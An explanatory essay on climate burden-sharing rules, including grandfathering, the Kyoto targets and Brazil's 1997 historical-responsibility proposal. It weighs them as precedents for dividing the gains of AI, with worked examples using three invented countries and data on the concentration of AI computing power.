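# Climate burden-sharing formulas as a precedent for dividing the benefits of AI

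## The problem of dividing a shared total, in climate and in AI

Climate burden-sharing is the question of how much each country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and who should pay for the cuts and for the damage that warming does. Governments have argued over it since 1990. Diplomats and scholars have proposed shares based on current emissions, population, past emissions and wealth, but governments have agreed on very few of these proposals. A similar question has come up about artificial intelligence (AI). If AI produces the wealth that many people expect, most of that wealth may go to the few countries and companies that build AI, and officials at the United Nations and elsewhere want it spread more widely. The climate talks offer evidence of what happens when states try to write rules for dividing a shared total.

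In both climate and AI, many parties have a claim on a shared total and start with very unequal holdings of it. No owner or court exists whose division all of them would accept. The atmosphere fits this description more closely than the benefits of AI do.

### The emissions budget

An emissions budget is the total amount of greenhouse gas the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Such a budget exists because carbon dioxide (CO2) accumulates in the air, and the warming it causes depends mainly on total emissions to date and much less on when they happened. Every tonne one country emits therefore leaves a tonne less for the others.

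In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes of CO2. It projected global emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, a rate that would use up the budget in less than four years. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, adds that 150 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying under 1.5°C. The budget is 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C, or 12 years at the present rate, and 1,035 billion tonnes for 2°C, or 24 years.

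Scientists do not fully agree on the size of the total. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Its summary chart, *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026), gives 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C from the start of 2026, down from 500 billion at the start of 2020. The choice of limit matters far more than this disagreement, because moving from 1.5°C to 2°C makes the total about seven times larger. The lower limit is no longer really an option, since the UN Environment Programme now regards warming beyond 1.5°C as unavoidable, according to the European Parliament's briefing *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

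China produces 32 per cent of the world's annual fossil CO2 emissions, the United States 13, India 8 and the European Union 6, according to CSIRO. Ranking them by emissions per person, or by total emissions over the past century, gives a different order, and much of the dispute has been over which measure should count.

### The 1992 convention and decision by consensus

Governments took up the problem in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they adopted in New York in May 1992 and opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the next month. It entered into force in 1994 and has 198 parties, practically every state in the world plus the European Union, according to the secretariat's summary, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

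Article 2 of the United Nations (1992) text sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It does not quantify that level, and the treaty does not divide the emissions that the level would allow among countries. The negotiators could agree on a principle and a list. The principle, common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), is that all states must act on climate change but do not owe the same effort, and that developed countries should take the lead. The list, Annex I, names the industrialised countries that carry heavier duties, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe. According to the UNFCCC summary, these countries were to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000.

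No court can fill the gap the treaty leaves. Under Article 14, countries in a dispute first negotiate. A court or arbitral tribunal can bind them only if both have accepted its jurisdiction beforehand. Otherwise the dispute goes to a conciliation commission, whose award is only a recommendation. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an opinion on what states owe, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025) called a landmark because it found states legally accountable for their emissions. But the opinion is advisory, and its effect on fairness is disputed. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) argues that the court's reading narrows the terms on which countries can argue for equity. Jennifer Bansard, who leads the team behind the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, still found "strong opposition" to a multilateral burden-sharing arrangement among every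 type of country that provides climate finance.

A country that dislikes its obligations can also leave. The United States' withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026).

The parties meet every year in the Conference of the Parties (COP). Each has one vote but almost never uses it. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this to the first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The draft rules of procedure contained an unremarkable clause, rule 42, that allowed a two-thirds majority to decide as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters, advised by lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel and car industries, insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted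 consensus for decisions about money, on which developing countries preferred a vote. The parties have never settled the matter, so they apply the draft rules without rule 42 at every conference and decide by consensus by default.

The parties to the UN climate convention have never defined consensus. Chairs usually take it to mean that nobody states an objection, but Depledge shows how much has depended on who is chairing. Six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference overruled Bolivia, declaring that "consensus does not mean unanimity". The convention allows a three-quarters majority to amend its text, but an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. No procedure lets a majority impose a share of the emissions budget on an unwilling country.

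The most recent conference, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall political decision for the first time since 2009. According to the European Parliament briefing, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties then refused a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* for the Third World Network, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out when many developing countries were ready to accept the text despite its faults. Either way, each camp could block what the other wanted. The parties still settled 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but they put off the item on how they take decisions.

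Parties can reach agreement by consensus. Depledge points out that they adopted both the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 without a voting rule. But consensus is hard to reach on a formula that divides a fixed total, because such a formula has visible losers and each of them can object.

### AI gains and who holds AI now

People expect AI to produce gains worth dividing partly because of what the technology may do and partly because of how much investors are spending on it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed faster medical progress, better education, higher food production and stronger local economies among the possible gains (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Guterres also complained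 that developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the private investment and that a third of humanity is still offline. Deliberate efforts to spread the economic and social gains of AI across countries are called AI benefit sharing. An early, modest example is a UN-supported network for building AI skills in developing countries, to which more than 20 states, including China, have agreed to contribute.

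Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, requires enormous computing power, so the ownership and location of chips show roughly how it is distributed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia chips provide over 60 per cent of that capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

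Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures by electrical power and uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners, puts China's share at about 11 per cent. The computing power used to train the largest models is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all of it, according to the writer Dror Poleg, who charted a database of notable models up to August 2026. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These owners are not always the developers of the best models. Much of the world's capacity still goes to companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, but Epoch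 AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years.

Computing power is far more concentrated than emissions. China, the United States and India together produce about half of the world's fossil CO2, and countries outside those three, Japan and the European Union produce another 38 per cent. Two countries have around nine-tenths of computing power. An agreement on sharing AI gains would therefore depend heavily on their governments, one of which is leaving the climate convention.

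Everyone else's claims are also harder to establish than in the climate case. Nobody owns the atmosphere, whereas chips and models have legal owners, who can say that the gains are theirs. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, provides evidence for a reply. The present boom relies on decades of academic work, and many poorer countries provide rare-earth metals and the labour of content moderators while having little say over the technology. Hundreds of millions of people in developing countries are exposed to its possible harms. None of this amounts to a right to a particular share, and no institution can rule on such claims. UNCTAD counts 118 countries that are party to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance, so AI does not yet have even a near-universal treaty like the one the climate talks began with.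 Unlike an emissions budget, which can only shrink, the gains from AI may grow, and on one view this should make the conflict milder.

### Division rules, baselines and Pareto improvements

A division rule is a formula or principle that turns facts about the parties, such as population, income or past use, into shares of a benefit or a burden. Flatmates who split the heating bill equally are using one such rule. Splitting it by room size or salary would be a different rule, and some flatmates would pay more under it.

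A baseline is the starting point for measuring a party's gain, loss or obligation. Someone who weighed 90 kilos in January, 80 in June and 85 today has lost five kilos or gained five, depending on the month they count from. The climate convention took 1990 as its baseline for the industrialised countries, which made the task easier for a country whose emissions were high that year. One could measure a country's gain from AI against its income today or against the income it would have had without AI. These two baselines give very different answers for a country that loses export business to automation.

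A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off than at the baseline. For example, two nurses make one when they swap shifts because each prefers the other's. Such deals are attractive where every party can object, but whether a deal qualifies depends on the baseline. Suppose the countries that suffer most from warming pay the large emitters to cut emissions. Everybody may gain compared with today's emissions. But if the baseline is a climate that nobody had warmed, the countries that pay are still worse off, because they are paying to recover only part of what they have lost.

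### An example with three countries

We can compare division rules by applying them to the same three invented countries, North, Middle and South. Together the countries emit 100 units a year and must cut that to 50.

| Share of the three-country total | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Present emissions | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Past emissions | 70% | 20% | 10% |
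| Income | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The average person in North emits 15 times as much as the average person in South and has 30 times the income. The new limit of 50 units equals North's current emissions, so North could keep emitting that much only if the other two stopped emitting altogether.

Four main rules have dominated the climate debate, and each draws on one row of the table:

- Grandfathering gives each country emission rights in proportion to what it already emits.
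- Equal per-capita rights give each country emission rights in proportion to its population.
- Historical responsibility assigns burdens in proportion to past emissions, or to the warming they caused.
- Capability assigns burdens according to a country's ability to bear costs, usually measured by income.

The formulas can also be mixed. The best-known mixture, contraction and convergence, moves from shares based on present use to equal shares per head by a set year. Grandfathering and equal per-capita rights divide the 50 units that the three countries may still emit, so each country wants a large share. Historical responsibility and capability usually divide the 50 units of cuts, or the bill for them, so each country wants a small share.

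## The Kyoto Protocol: cuts measured from what each country already emitted

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 was the first agreement under the climate convention to give individual countries binding emission limits. It covered only the industrialised countries in Annex I, and it set each limit as a percentage of the country's 1990 emissions. This comes close to grandfathering, because a country that had emitted a great deal in 1990 received a large allowance even if it accepted a fairly strict percentage.

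### The grandfathering rule

To calculate a country's allowance under grandfathering, multiply its share of present emissions by the cap:

allowance = (own present emissions ÷ total present emissions) × cap

In the three-country example, North emits 50 of the 100 units, so under a cap of 50 it receives 50/100 × 50 = 25. Middle receives 15 and South 10. Each country has to halve its emissions, because dividing a smaller total in the old proportions means the same percentage cut for everyone. The 15-fold gap in emissions per person between North and South stays the same.

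Negotiators need only one statistic per country to apply this rule, and an equal percentage cut sounds fair. The rule is harder to defend to South, because its people emit little and would still have to halve their emissions.

### How governments arrived at the 1997 targets

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to negotiate stronger limits for Annex I countries and exempted developing countries from new commitments. The European Union then proposed a flat rate, with developed countries cutting their emissions of a basket of gases to 15 per cent below 1990 levels by 2010. Much of the March 1997 negotiating session centred on this proposal, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997).

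The United States also wanted a single rate at first. According to a diplomatic cable released by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group at George Washington University, an American official told Japan's trade ministry in November 1996 that governments would find it impossible to agree on different rates for different countries. The ministry disagreed, arguing that too many factors affect a country's emissions for one rate to suit all.

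Several governments proposed indicators for adjusting the rate. France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, favoured emissions per head. Norway, which has abundant hydropower, included emissions per unit of economic output in its formula. Iceland wanted recognition for the renewable energy it already had. Australia, which had a growing population and exported coal and energy-intensive goods, wanted the targets to reflect population growth and those exports. The economist Michael Grubb remarked that each indicator suited the country that proposed it.

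The flat rate also suited the EU, which had proposed it. American officials complained that the EU would meet its goal partly through the fall in emissions that followed German reunification. The EU also planned to divide its own total among its members at very unequal rates, while asking other countries to accept a uniform one.

In October 1997 Japan suggested a compromise: an overall cut of 5 per cent, with room for differences between countries. At the opening in Kyoto, the outgoing conference president, Zimbabwe's Chen Chimutengwende, called for a fair system for apportioning emission limits. Russia proposed to fix each country's emissions budget by a procedure set out in an annex. Delegates adopted no such procedure. The last committee session began at one in the morning on 11 December, and about twelve hours later, as IISD recorded, the full conference met to adopt the protocol. It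 contained these limits, among others:

| Party | Average emissions in 2008–2012, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Union | 8% lower |
| United States | 7% lower |
| Japan | 6% lower |
| Russia | no change |
| Australia | 8% higher |
| Iceland | 10% higher |

The limits added up to a cut of at least 5 per cent for the industrialised countries as a group, but it is hard to find an indicator that would produce the individual limits. *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) reproduces World Bank figures for 2009 in which carbon dioxide emissions were 17.3 tonnes per person in the United States and 18.2 in Australia. Both countries were rich, yet their targets were 15 percentage points apart. The three largest economies started from very different offers but ended with targets spaced one point apart, because each had to be able to tell its voters that its rivals were making a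 similar effort. Australia held out for a higher limit, and because the conference worked by consensus, its refusal would have hurt everyone else.

Each country's allowance under the Kyoto Protocol depended mostly on what it had emitted in the base year, and the negotiated percentages made a smaller difference. The strictest limit allowed a party 92 per cent of its 1990 emissions and the loosest allowed 110 per cent, so the most generous multiplier was only 1.2 times the least generous. Emissions per person differed far more. In Knight's figures, the average American emitted three times as much as the average French person.

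### The 1990 baseline and the surplus in Russia and Ukraine

The choice of 1990 had large consequences because the Soviet Union broke up the following year. Factories closed across the region, and by the time of the Kyoto conference Russia's emissions were more than a third below their 1990 level. Russia and Ukraine still obtained limits equal to their 1990 emissions. They could meet these limits without any climate policy and have allowances left over, which critics called "hot air".

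By the end of 2012, Russia's surplus was about 5.8 billion tonnes, roughly a third of its allowance for the five years. Ukraine's was about 2.6 billion tonnes, more than half of its allowance. Together, the two surpluses exceeded a year of United States emissions at the time.

The protocol let countries trade allowances, so a country could sell any it did not use. *The Economics of the Kyoto Protocol* (Grubb, 2003) describes the treaty's market instruments, which include this trading, as unprecedented in an international treaty of this scope. Suppose that Middle has an allowance of 30 units, equal to its old emissions, but a slump has reduced its actual emissions to 20. If North buys the ten spare units, it can emit ten more than its own limit and both countries still comply, even though the cut that the treaty appears to require had already happened because of the slump.

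Other countries also benefited from how their baselines were set. Several former communist states negotiated base years before 1990, when their industries were still running at full capacity. Australia secured a clause that let it count emissions from land clearing in its 1990 total. This raised its starting point, and because land clearing had already declined by 1997, the target became easier to meet. A government that cannot get a better percentage can ask for a better base year, which attracts less attention.

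### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

In the United States, the main dispute was over which countries had to accept limits at all. On 12 June 1997, Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a resolution on the coming treaty. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) gives the text and the speeches. The resolution opposed signing any agreement that bound Annex I countries to new limits unless developing countries also accepted specific, scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

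Byrd argued that developing countries would emit more carbon dioxide than the industrial countries by 2015, with China alone passing the United States, and that American companies would move factories to countries without emissions limits. He did not dispute the need to act on climate change, but Senator Larry Craig, a co-sponsor, doubted that human activity was causing much warming. The resolution could unite people who disagreed about the science because they all objected to exempting developing countries.

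The three-country example supports Byrd's first point. If North alone accepts a limit and cuts by 5 per cent, its emissions fall from 50 to 47.5 units. Growth of 5 per cent in the combined emissions of Middle and South, from 50 to 52.5, cancels the whole cut. China passed the United States in emissions about a decade earlier than Byrd forecast. But developing countries argued at Kyoto that the countries responsible for most past emissions should move first, as the convention had already said.

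The Senate passed the resolution in July 1997 by 95 votes to 0. It was not legally binding, but ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, so other governments could see that the Senate would reject an agreement without commitments from China and India. President Clinton's negotiators tried to obtain such commitments and failed. His administration never submitted the protocol for ratification because, according to the National Security Archive, officials knew it was doomed. President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. According to Biniaz in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, the resolution shaped the climate policy of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations, since its wording covered later agreements as well as Kyoto.

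The American refusal also increased Russia's bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only once Annex I countries with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. Without the United States and Australia, the remaining countries had about 62 per cent, and Russia accounted for 17 points of that. Russia's high emissions in 1990, which had given it a surplus to sell, therefore also gave it a veto over the treaty. Russia ratified late in 2004, and the protocol entered into force the next February.

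### Can past emissions justify future ones?

Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, observes that politicians have arguably used grandfathering more than any other rule for dividing emissions, although it is also the rule philosophers have opposed most. In 2009 the philosopher Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. He objected that it would keep people in poor countries poor by denying them the emissions they need for development, and that it would reward countries for the behaviour that caused climate change.

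Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, defended grandfathering using John Locke's account of property in land. On that account, a person may fence off and farm common land if they waste none of it and leave enough land of equal quality for others. Some people end up with larger plots, but nobody has grounds for complaint, because nobody is worse off. When the spare land runs out, nobody may fence off more, but existing owners keep their plots.

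Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The first steam engine in England did no harm to anyone in Tuvalu. Bovens argues that industrial countries acquired some claim to keep using the atmosphere because, for some time, they used it productively while leaving enough for everybody else. He compares this to a lake with too many fishing boats. When stocks fall, the authorities usually base quotas at least partly on what people have invested in boats, rather than giving every resident of the area an equal share.

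Eric Neumayer had already objected in 2000 that even Robert Nozick, the best-known modern defender of Lockean property, allowed appropriation only if it did not worsen the situation of others, and global warming clearly does worsen it. Bovens accepts this for emissions after the safe capacity ran out, and thinks rich countries owe compensation for them. His claim concerns only the earlier, harmless use. But he does not know when the harmless period ended, and simply proposes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then. If most of the inequality developed later, there is little legitimate use left to protect.

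Bovens also limits the claim as time passes. If the United States had emitted 100 times as much per head as India when the safe capacity ran out, he writes, fixing that ratio for ever would be close to "moral madness". He uses Nozick's example of a desert where every well but one dries up. The owner of the remaining well may not charge whatever he likes, because the others now depend on him for survival. A country without emission rights is in a similar position to the people without a well, since it cannot earn the money to buy those rights without industry. Bovens therefore supports shares that start unequal and steadily converge, along with payments from rich countries to poor ones.

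Other philosophers doubt the Lockean argument itself. Schuessler (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, concludes that it fails, but defends temporary grandfathering, arguing that rich countries had the bad luck to learn about warming after they had come to depend on fossil fuels. Carl Knight, quoted by Kamminga, objects that emissions "just do not seem intrinsically entitlement-granting". Kamminga proposes basing the claim on the creation of fossil resources instead, since coal was of little use until particular societies learned to exploit it. This gives inventors some credit for the know-how, but their inventions did not increase the amount of carbon dioxide that the atmosphere can safely hold, which is what countries have to divide.

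Knight defends grandfathering by pointing to its effects. If two equally rich people, High and Low, emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10, equal shares would require High to cut 5 tonnes and Low to cut nothing. Full grandfathering would allow them about 6.7 and 3.3 tonnes. Knight suggests something like 6 and 4, because High has built a life around high emissions, perhaps in a town without public transport, and would find the change harder. On this view, past emissions are one reason for a larger share, but other reasons can outweigh it. He thinks the needs of poor countries nearly always do, so the argument mainly affects how rich countries divide the burden among themselves.

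In Knight's real-world example, a limit of 6 tonnes per person would have required Australia to cut its 2009 emissions by 67 per cent but Germany by only 33 per cent. Knight instead proposes 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany, and describes these as cuts of 56 and 44 per cent. The 44 per cent is a mistake, because Germany emitted 9 tonnes per person and a reduction to 4 is also a cut of 56 per cent. Since both countries would cut by the same percentage, the example is full grandfathering. Moderate grandfathering would have to give Australia less than 8 tonnes.

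The philosopher Axel Gosseries argued that people who lose from the end of an obviously illegitimate arrangement deserve no compensation. Men, for example, cannot ask women to compensate them for the end of discrimination in men's favour. Knight replies that men who lose a great deal might still ask for help from men who lose little, and that high emitters can similarly ask other rich people for help. This is a reasonable answer, but it again limits the argument to the rich. Knight also admits that his case is weaker for anyone who measures advantage by resources instead of by how well people's lives go.

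Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*. They argue that the utilitarian case for moderate grandfathering assumes countries must make their cuts at home. If Australia can pay for cheaper cuts abroad, a small allowance no longer forces a painful change on its people. Knight had partly anticipated this, noting that Australia would still be poorer by the price of the permits. Trade therefore removes the worry about wasteful and abrupt cuts, but people can still disagree about who should pay.

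Neither defence gives much support to the 1990 baseline that governments chose. Bovens's defence covers only emissions from before the safe capacity ran out. Knight's is meant to protect people from the burden of changing how they live, which doesn't justify allowances for Russian factories that had already closed.

### How present emissions affect newer calculations

Few researchers now propose grandfathering as a fair rule, but Robiou du Pont and colleagues found that it still influences studies of fair emissions cuts through the choice of starting point. Researchers often calculate a fair path of emissions for each country and compare it with the country's national pledge (NDC), the target it sets for itself under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Most of these paths begin at the country's present emissions and move gradually towards the level that a principle of fairness requires. Each time researchers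 update a study, they start again from the latest emissions.

Suppose a fair rule would give North 10 units, but North emits 50, and researchers allow it 20 years to move from 50 to 10 in a straight line. A study that starts in 2015 gives North 20 units for 2030. If North does nothing and still emits 50 units in 2025, a new study that starts that year gives it 40 units for 2030. Because North waited, a pledge of 40 units for 2030, which was twice as high as it should be in the older study, looks fair in the newer one.

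The remedy is to start the path at the fair level, even if this means a sudden jump from actual emissions. Robiou du Pont and colleagues do this in two ways, both of which separate the ordinary emissions in a global scenario from the carbon dioxide the world will have to remove from the air.

- One method assigns the removals in proportion to national income. It then divides the ordinary emissions so that every country's total per head, from 1990 to 2100, comes out equal.
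- The other method divides ordinary emissions in proportion to population divided by income per head, and assigns removals according to past emissions.

In the three-country example with a cap of 50, the second method's rule for ordinary emissions gives North about 0.3 units, Middle 4.8 and South 44.9, compared with 25, 15 and 10 under grandfathering. South would receive more than twice what it now emits and could sell the surplus. North could not comply through domestic cuts alone and would have to pay for cuts elsewhere.

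For a 1.5°C limit, the United States, Canada and Australia have allowances below zero before 2035 under both methods. Most countries' pledges either fit the 1.5°C limit or would not fit even a 4°C limit. Many countries in sub-Saharan Africa have promised more than their share requires. The pledges of the G7 countries, Russia and China account for most of the gap between what the world has promised for 2030 and what it needs.

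The choice of starting point also changes how rich countries rank against each other. When the researchers added a 20-year transition to the second method, Canada and Australia each moved nine places down the G20 ranking of countries with the most left to do, and the United States and South Korea each moved eight. A gradual transition therefore favours the countries that have done least, at the expense of both poor countries and other rich ones. *Countries' carbon budget math is broken*, a summary from the lead researcher's institution, Utrecht University, lists the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as having the largest gaps without the transition.

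These figures depend on contestable choices. Counting past emissions from 1950 instead of 1990 would make the results harsher for countries that industrialised early, and the 1.5°C limit is now out of reach. But repeated updating would favour countries that are slow to cut emissions under any limit and any principle of fairness, as long as the path starts from present emissions. The remedy is vulnerable because it relies on rich countries paying for large cuts abroad, and the researchers acknowledge that these countries have not kept their past financial promises. The calculations may have more effect in court than in negotiations. Judges have used fair-share studies to decide whether a government's target is adequate, so a researcher's choice of starting point can influence whether a country loses its case.

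## Brazil's 1997 proposal and later rules based on past emissions and wealth

In 1997, while the industrialised countries argued over flat rates and indicators, Brazil proposed a formula based on historical responsibility, which would divide the Kyoto cuts according to how much warming each country had caused. It also proposed a penalty for countries that missed their targets.

### How Brazil's formula worked

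Government of Brazil's *Proposed Elements of a Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention* (1997) objects that a flat percentage cut penalises countries that had kept their emissions low up to 1990. It also argues that a single year's emissions are a poor measure of responsibility. The burning oil wells of Kuwait, for example, had emitted enormous amounts for a short time with almost no effect on the climate. Brazil's alternative has four steps:

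1. Estimate what each country emitted in every past year.
2. Work out how much of that gas is still in the air. About 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide from 1990 would remain in 2020, but only 8 per cent of the methane.
3. Add up the gas in the air year by year to estimate the warming it has caused. An old tonne of carbon dioxide counts for more than a recent one, because it has trapped heat for longer.
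4. Divide the group's total cut in proportion to each country's share of the warming.

In short:

country's cut = (warming it caused ÷ warming the group caused) × group's cut

In the three-country example, past emissions can serve as a proxy for contribution to warming. North caused 70 per cent of the warming, Middle 20 and South 10, so the cut of 50 units splits into 35, 10 and 5. North may then emit 15 units, Middle 20 and South 15, compared with 25, 15 and 10 under grandfathering. But the formula divides only the cut, which each country subtracts from its current emissions, so current emissions strongly affect the result. The average person in North would still emit six times as much as the average person in South.

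Brazil applied the formula only to Annex I countries, which together would cut their emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. To illustrate it, Brazil used a proposal by small island states for a 20 per cent cut by 2010:

| Country | Share of Annex I emissions in 1990 | Share of Annex I warming | Cut by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4% | 14% | 63% |
| Germany | 7% | 10% | 27% |
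| United States | 37% | 42% | 23% |
| Russia | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Australia | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Japan | 8% | 4% | 9% |

Britain does so badly because it industrialised early and by 1990 emitted little compared with its past. By the same calculation, a group cut of 30 per cent would have required Britain to cut its emissions by about 95 per cent. Some of these differences also come from the data. Brazil had national figures only from 1950, so it projected each country's growth rate between 1950 and 1973 back to 1840. Japan's emissions grew very fast in those years, so the projection gave it almost no emissions before the war.

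A country that exceeded its ceiling could buy spare units from another industralised country, with each unit equal to one tonne of carbon in the air for one year. If the group as a whole exceeded its ceiling, the countries over their own ceilings would pay $3.33 per excess unit, which Brazil estimated was equivalent to about $10 per tonne of carbon avoided. The money would go into a clean development fund for projects in developing countries, with at most a tenth for adapting to climate change.

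Each developing country could have drawn on the fund up to its share of the warming that developing countries had caused, so China could have claimed up to 30 per cent, India 9 per cent and Brazil 3 per cent. Brazil reasoned that money should go where it would cut emissions most. This makes sense for a fund that pays for cuts, but it left little for the countries most exposed to warming. The Maldives could have claimed less than 0.001 per cent. Brazil described the proposal as neutral towards itself, although it would have had no emissions target and could have drawn on the fund.

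### What became of the proposal

At Kyoto, negotiators from the United States, Japan, Brazil, China and other countries turned Brazil's proposed fund into the Clean Development Mechanism. Under it, a rich country or a company pays for a project that reduces emissions in a developing country, and the rich country counts the reduction towards its own target. The fund would have charged countries for missing their targets, but the mechanism gave them a cheaper way to comply. In *A Brazilian Proposal*, published in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, Qaiyum complained that industrialised countries had perverted the original idea. Brazil did well out of the change. By October 2018 it had registered 343 projects, the third most of any host country, according to Ipea's *Legacy of the CDM*.

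The Kyoto conference did not adopt the formula but asked the convention's scientific advisory body to examine it. When that body met in Bonn in June 1998, the European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Australia raised doubts about reconstructing past emissions, and even Greenpeace thought the method needed work. The draft conclusions, UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (1998), describe the fund as "overtaken" by the new mechanism and leave the rest of the proposal to scientists.

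The doubts had some basis, because Brazil's simplified equation let warming build up without loss of heat. edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases* reported that the method was too hard on industrialised countries. Brazil presented a revised version in 1999. In 2003 Britain, Brazil and Germany brought together an international group of scientists, known as MATCH, to test the calculations.

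UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* (2006) reports the group's results. Countries that belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in 1990 had caused about 40 per cent of the warming up to 2000. Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had caused 14 per cent, Asia 24, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together 22. The first two groups, which cover nearly the same countries as Annex I, add up to 54 per cent, whereas Brazil had put Annex I's share of warming in 1990 at 88 per cent. Much of the gap arises because Brazil counted only carbon dioxide from energy and cement, while MATCH also included other gases and land clearing.

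The choice of climate model made little difference to these shares. In June 2008 the advisory body's draft conclusions, UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil* (2008), accepted that the work had produced "robust methodologies", although the data on land clearing remained uncertain, and closed the agenda item. The parties had an answer to the scientific question after ten years, but did not use it to set any country's target.

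Brazil tried again at the Warsaw conference in 2013, when governments were preparing to set their own targets for the agreement due in Paris. In *Development of a Reference Methodology on Historical Responsibilities by the IPCC* (2013), the Government of Brazil asked the UN's climate science panel for a simple way to calculate each country's contribution to warming since 1850. Governments would consult the results when they chose their targets. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, adopted the proposal as its own.

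Chiew reports in *SBSTA* that the United States objected that the work would take at least two years, consider only one dimension of the problem and give some countries an excuse to do less. The European Union, Australia and Canada also opposed it, partly because of the timetable. Brazil answered that it wanted a reference table, which would not determine anyone's commitments. The Third World Network reported that the parties reached no consensus and closed the item.

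In 1998 rich countries mostly criticised the data and the method. By 2013 scientists had dealt with much of that criticism, but the same governments opposed even an advisory table. This suggests they disliked the likely result more than the method. Still, the American objection has some merit, because a rule based only on past emissions requires the least from countries whose emissions have only recently begun to grow.

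### Equal cumulative emissions per head

A stricter version of historical responsibility divides all emissions, past and future, in proportion to population. Each country then subtracts what it has already emitted:

remaining budget = population share × (past emissions + remaining total) − own past emissions

Suppose the three countries have emitted 1,000 units so far and can emit 500 more. With a tenth of the population, North is entitled to 150 of the 1,500 units, but it has emitted 700, so its remaining budget is minus 550. Middle is entitled to 450 and has emitted 200, which leaves 250. South is entitled to 900 and has emitted 100, which leaves 800.

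Even if North closed every factory tomorrow, it would still owe 550 units. It would have to remove that amount from the air or buy rights to it from Middle and South, which together hold rights to 1,050 units. Only 500 of those can be emitted safely, and North's purchases would retire the other 550. If North took ten more years to phase out fossil fuels and emitted 200 units in that time, it would owe 750. A negative budget therefore works mainly as a debt. It requires a market or a system of payments between states, and a government willing to explain to its voters why they owe money even after they stop emitting.

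The rule also applies today's population to emissions from more than a century. This benefits countries whose populations have grown quickly, even though most of the people now counted were not alive when the early emissions occurred. Using each past year's population would avoid this but reduce the shares of many poor countries.

### Greenhouse Development Rights

Neither rule accounts for whether a country can afford its share. Russia and Ukraine, for example, emitted a great deal in the Soviet period without becoming rich. *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) describes in detail Greenhouse Development Rights, a rule that combines past emissions with capability.

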